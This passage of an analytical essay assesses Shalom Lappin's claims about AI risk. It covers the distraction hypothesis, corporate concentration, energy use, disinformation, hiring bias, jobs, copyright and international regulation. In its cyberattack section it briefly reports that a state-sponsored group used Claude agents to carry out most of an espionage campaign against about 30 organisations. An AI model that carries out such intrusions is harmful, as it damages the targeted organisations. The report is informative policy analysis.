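Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about distraction directly. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total from the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Three groups each read five news headlines with opening paragraphs. The first group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, the second about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing.

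Headlines about existential risk made people believe more strongly that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The last experiment, with 4,800 Americans, repeated all three measures.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | Last experiment |
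|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood in the next ten years | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines were a distraction, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, and it falls just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The correction is important because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The drop also did not reappear in the last experiment, where people in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

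This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. But survey respondents can worry about everything at once, while governments have limited time and money. Richards and colleagues make this point about finite attention, and give an example of a real conflict. Limits on the open release of AI models might help stop a dangerous system from spreading, but they could also make it harder to promote transparency or prevent monopolies. To show that extinction warnings divert attention or resources from problems like bias and lost jobs in practice, Lappin would need evidence about laws, budgets or research funding.

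The limited evidence on politics doesn't suggest that fear of extinction dominates. Brookings notes that policymakers had moved away from the subject by the Paris AI summit of 2025, and approves of the shift. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, want the public to push for AI regulation, but argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearer harms, such as effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. Lappin could use this as a reason to campaign on present harms, but if messages about extinction don't mobilise people, they are unlikely to be drawing much energy away from other causes.

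### What remains of the argument

Lappin's demand for evidence works well as a test of claims about existing systems, but not as a rule for when to start preparing. His claim that superintelligence lacks a factual basis was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now, and calling superintelligence unlikely requires a forecast. His claim that worrying about it distracts from present harms is probably wrong about public opinion and unproven about policy. Even if present harms need more attention, as he argues, it doesn't follow that governments should ignore the larger danger.

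Lappin has mostly stood by his forecast since the book came out. In October 2025, he published a Quillette essay against the 2030 forecast for artificial general intelligence. *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI* (Lappin, 2025), published the same month, describes deep neural networks as still limited in general reasoning about the real world. His June 2026 paper concludes that LLMs are not "agents of general intelligence", but it doesn't discuss superintelligence or existential risk. All three were published before OpenAI's pause and its figures on automated research.

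## The dangers Lappin calls actual, and his proposals for policy

In 2017 Lappin saw job losses as the main real danger from AI. *Urgent policy actions needed to address real AI threats, scientist reveals*, the publisher's announcement of his book, reports that he now also worries about the dominance of a few technology companies, damage to the environment, disinformation and hate speech, biased decisions, and the unpaid use of copyrighted work. Most of his remedies require governments to make technology companies do things that cost them money.

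### Corporate power

Lappin's main figure is that companies produced 32 major machine learning models in 2022 and universities only three. This matches the count in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, part of an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute. The table adds later counts from the 2024 and 2026 editions.

| Year | Companies | Universities | Companies and universities together |
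|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 32 | 3 | not given |
| 2023 | 51 | 15 | 21 |
| 2025 | 87 | 1 | 5 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the latest count uses a list that the research group Epoch AI picks by hand and keeps adding to. The universities' total can also vary a lot from year to year, and it was 15 in 2023. But universities built only one of the 95 models counted in 2025, so there is little doubt that companies build the leading systems. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 between them.

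In his 2024 article, Lappin argued that this concentration distorts research. Only large companies can afford to train the biggest models, so most other researchers become their clients and make small changes to their products. Questions that matter less to the companies, such as how to learn from little data or build more transparent systems, get less attention. The model counts support his claim about who trains the biggest models but not his claim about neglected questions, because they don't record what researchers study. To show that commercial aims have changed the direction of research, Lappin would need to compare research topics before and after the companies took over.

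Freely downloadable models make outsiders less dependent on developers. Researchers can inspect and change the weights, and can keep using the model if the developer raises prices. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of these models, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best closed model available to the public. But companies make these models too, and people who download one usually can't see how it was trained, which they would need to know to build it differently. In 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it open source for only four.

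The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI is a better counterexample. Its Olmo 3.1 Think 32B has about one-ninetieth as many parameters as Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Stanford HAI calls their results comparable on several benchmarks. That seems a little generous, since an Olmo 3 model scored 78% on a school mathematics competition, compared with 93% for Grok 4. Still, careful selection of training data can make up for some of the difference in spending.

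Downloadable models therefore weaken Lappin's complaint that outsiders can only be clients, but they only slightly weaken his complaint that companies decide what gets built. They also don't reduce the concentration in hardware. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip.

### Energy

Training GPT-4 reportedly took about 50 gigawatt hours of electricity, enough to supply about 4,800 American homes for a year at roughly 10,500 kilowatt hours per home. If the announcement's garbled figure for chip factories means a constant 100 megawatts, one factory would use 876 gigawatt hours a year, more than 17 times as much as training GPT-4. Only some of that would be for AI, since chip factories also have customers outside AI.

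A single training run is a poor measure of AI's total demand for electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt hours in 2025. That is 9,700 times Lappin's figure for GPT-4, and about 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt hours that the world used, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The data-centre total includes ordinary computing such as email and video streaming, but consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for data centres as a whole.

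The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Replacing every internet search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 terawatt hours a year. But generating video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as that kind of query, so total use keeps growing. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt hours in 2030, around 3% of world electricity demand, and to cause about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035.

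These are moderate shares of the world total, but the effects on a town can be much larger. By 2027, a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. A large new customer can raise everyone's electricity prices if the region has little spare capacity, or lower them if it has plenty, because the customer shares the fixed costs of the grid.

Figures for emissions and water are less certain, because many companies don't publish what they use. Stanford HAI estimates that training GPT-4 emitted 5,184 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent and training Grok 4 emitted 72,816 tons, about as much as 4,000 Americans emit in a year. Its chapter compares the water GPT-4o uses in a year to the drinking needs of 12 million people, but its web summary, *Research and Development* (2026), gives 1.2 million, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

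The announcement's only remedy for environmental damage is international regulation of technology companies in general. The IEA suggests more specific measures, such as making data centres pay a fair share of the cost of grid upgrades and connecting them sooner if they agree to cut their demand when the grid is short of power. A national or regional regulator could do both without waiting for a treaty.

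### Disinformation and hate speech

Lappin fears that convincing fakes will become common and that people will find it harder and harder to tell facts from malicious fiction. He predicts that shared beliefs will give way to "doubt, recrimination, and chaos" as a result.

AI-made material has become common. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Introduction* (2025) to its issue on disruptive technology describes new kinds of misinformation that are easier than ever to spread at scale. Stanford HAI cites research by the marketing firm Graphite suggesting that, from January 2025, AI generated over half of newly published online content. That figure shows how easy text has become to produce, but it includes accurate material and so doesn't measure how much of the content deceives people.

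Fakes don't become influential just because there are many of them. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI described five campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models for tasks such as writing articles and social media comments. None seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result.

AI makes forgeries cheaper, but a propagandist still needs an outlet that people trust. This suggests that the number of fakes can grow enormously without their influence growing as much. The evidence is limited, though, because a company can report only on campaigns it caught using its products, and later campaigns may have done better.

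Lappin's second prediction is much harder to test, and the spread of AI-made material doesn't show that shared belief has broken down. But there is a plausible reason to worry. In an Economic.bg interview, *The battle with AI generated content is about to be lost*, Professor Lewandowsky explains that people evolved to believe others by default, which usually makes sense because our neighbours rarely lie to us about everyday things. Easily made fakes exploit that habit. If people respond by trusting nothing, they will also reject true reports, and LLMs' tendency to invent facts gives them another reason to.

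Much hateful material has a commercial motive. Conway Hall's advertisement for a talk by the reporter Niamh McIntyre describes AI-made content in Britain that often promotes far-right narratives about immigration and Islam. Many of the accounts that pose as British patriots operate from South Asia, usually to make money.

Lappin thinks technology companies have failed to regulate themselves, and he wants governments to lead the response while protecting free expression. These two aims conflict whenever a platform has to judge posts in bulk. Suppose one in 1,000 of 100 million posts is disinformation, and a filter judges 99% of both false and honest posts correctly. It would catch 99,000 of the 100,000 false posts but also remove 999,000 honest ones. A large fine for every false post left up would encourage platforms to remove even more.

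Narrower rules avoid some of this problem. A platform can stop paying accounts that lie about who runs them without deciding whether their posts are true. Governments can also require labels on AI-made political ads, though a foreign intelligence service won't obey. Viewers may also learn to ignore the labels if they appear on ads that only use AI for harmless background footage.

### Biased decisions

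Lappin is concerned about bias in health care, hiring and financial services. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on hiring, suggests that bias can persist even when a person makes the final decision. In the experiment, 528 people chose between job candidates for 16 occupations, using CVs of controlled quality. Names and membership of certain groups indicated whether a candidate was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Without AI, or with recommendations that showed no racial preference, people chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases.

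The researchers simulated the AI and chose how biased it would be, so the experiment measures how people respond to bias, not how common bias is in real hiring software. The 90% figure is also the most extreme result. But an overseer who mostly follows the AI adds little protection, so the experiment weakens the case for human oversight, a popular safeguard that the EU's AI Act, for example, partly relies on for high-risk uses such as hiring.

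The announcement includes no specific remedy for bias. Regulators could require employers to test their software by submitting the same CV under different names and comparing the results. The test works even if nobody understands how the model reaches its decisions, which is useful because Lappin considers LLMs opaque. It would miss bias based on other details, such as employment gaps, which are more common among women.

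### Jobs

Lappin expects automation to displace workers in many sectors. Evidence suggests that it may affect young people first. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied American payroll records from late 2022 onwards. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

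This doesn't prove that AI caused the fall. Higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom could also have slowed recruitment, though the researchers allowed for changes that affected each firm as a whole. Yale's Budget Lab, in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), found no discernible disruption to overall American employment in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Both findings could be right, because young people in the most exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce.

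Lappin proposes large public investment in services and alternative kinds of employment. This would do more for young people than help for laid-off workers would, because people who never got a first office job wouldn't qualify for that help. The main objection is cost. Employing a million people at $60,000 each, for example, would cost $60 billion a year. If interest rates explain the fall in hiring, jobs should return and a temporary programme would be enough, but if AI has replaced the work, governments would have to pay for much longer.

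### Cyberattacks

Neither the announcement nor the publisher's description of Lappin's book lists cyberattacks among his subjects, so they are probably a minor theme at most. This is a serious gap in a list of actual dangers. The IEA warns that AI could make cyberattacks easier and more powerful, and that energy systems have new weak points as they rely more on digital technology. Attackers already use AI agents. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described how a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to target about 30 organisations. The agents carried out most of the operation, and the group broke into a few of them.

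Anthropic banned the accounts it identified. Such misuse is a problem for anyone who wants to reduce corporate power by making models freely available, because a company can cut off a customer who misuses its service but can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

### Copyright

Lappin wants AI companies to get copyright holders' consent, compensate them, and list the materials they train their systems on. The list matters most in practice, because authors can't refuse permission or demand payment if they don't know that a company used their work. But companies have become less transparent. The average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40, according to a Fudan University commentary on the 2026 AI Index.

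European law already includes a weaker version of Lappin's proposal. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's template, developers name large public data sets and the web domains from which they took the most text, but not individual works, so a novelist could not learn from the summary whether a company had copied her novel. Developers must also respect copyright holders who have opted out of data mining, whereas Lappin would require companies to ask permission first.

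The largest American settlement pays authors but doesn't give them a right to refuse the use of their books for training. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but that building a library of pirated copies was not, so the payment was for piracy. Under that ruling, a company that bought one copy of each book could train on it without asking the author or paying anything more.

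| | Lappin's proposal | EU AI Act | Anthropic settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Company must ask first | Holder can opt out | None for past copying |
| Payment | Yes | Not required | About $3,000 per book |
| Disclosure | List of materials | Summary of main sources | List of the books covered |

Licensing deals come closer to what Lappin wants. In May 2025 the *New York Times* agreed to let Amazon train on its content, and that autumn Universal Music and Warner Music settled lawsuits against the song generator Udio by licensing their music for a new service. But an individual blogger can't negotiate with Amazon the way a large publisher can. Collective licensing could help. One organisation would collect the fees and divide them among its members, much as music societies do for radio.

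The proposal also conflicts with Lappin's aim of reducing corporate power. If a licence cost $3,000 per book, half a million books would cost $1.5 billion, which Amazon could afford but a university could not. Governments could exempt noncommercial research or charge small developers less, but they would have to stop large companies from getting data through a university partner.

### Regulation across borders

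Lappin thinks individual countries lack the resources and legal powers to control companies of this size, so he wants them to regulate together. According to Queen Mary University of London's summary of his third lecture, he considered constraining technology companies for the public good complex and challenging.

He suggests using trade agreements for enforcement. Presumably, countries would write rules for AI into an agreement, and a member that failed to apply them to its own companies would face tariffs or lose access to the others' markets. A country too small to regulate Google on its own would have the other members' support.

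This threat works only on countries that want to join. American developers produced 50 of the notable models of 2025 and Chinese developers 30, and many governments already hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind their rivals. Trade agreements have also protected technology companies from regulation. The one the United States, Canada and Mexico signed in 2018 generally stopped governments from demanding a product's source code as a condition of sale, and limited platforms' liability for what their users post.

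A large market can do a good deal to regulate AI companies without a global agreement. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, and lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company could keep a model out of the EU, but it would give up a market of about 450 million people. Smaller countries need Lappin's proposal more, because a company can more easily do without their customers.

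Common rules on speech would be the hardest to agree on, because countries that could agree on a tariff might still disagree about what counts as hate speech. A chapter in *Defeating Disinformation*, a Cambridge book on platform regulation, considers geoblocking, in which a platform hides a post in one country and leaves it up in another. Geoblocking may be costly, and users can get around it, but it lets each community apply its own standards. For disinformation and hate speech, governments may therefore do better to agree on which of them can regulate a given post than on which posts to ban.
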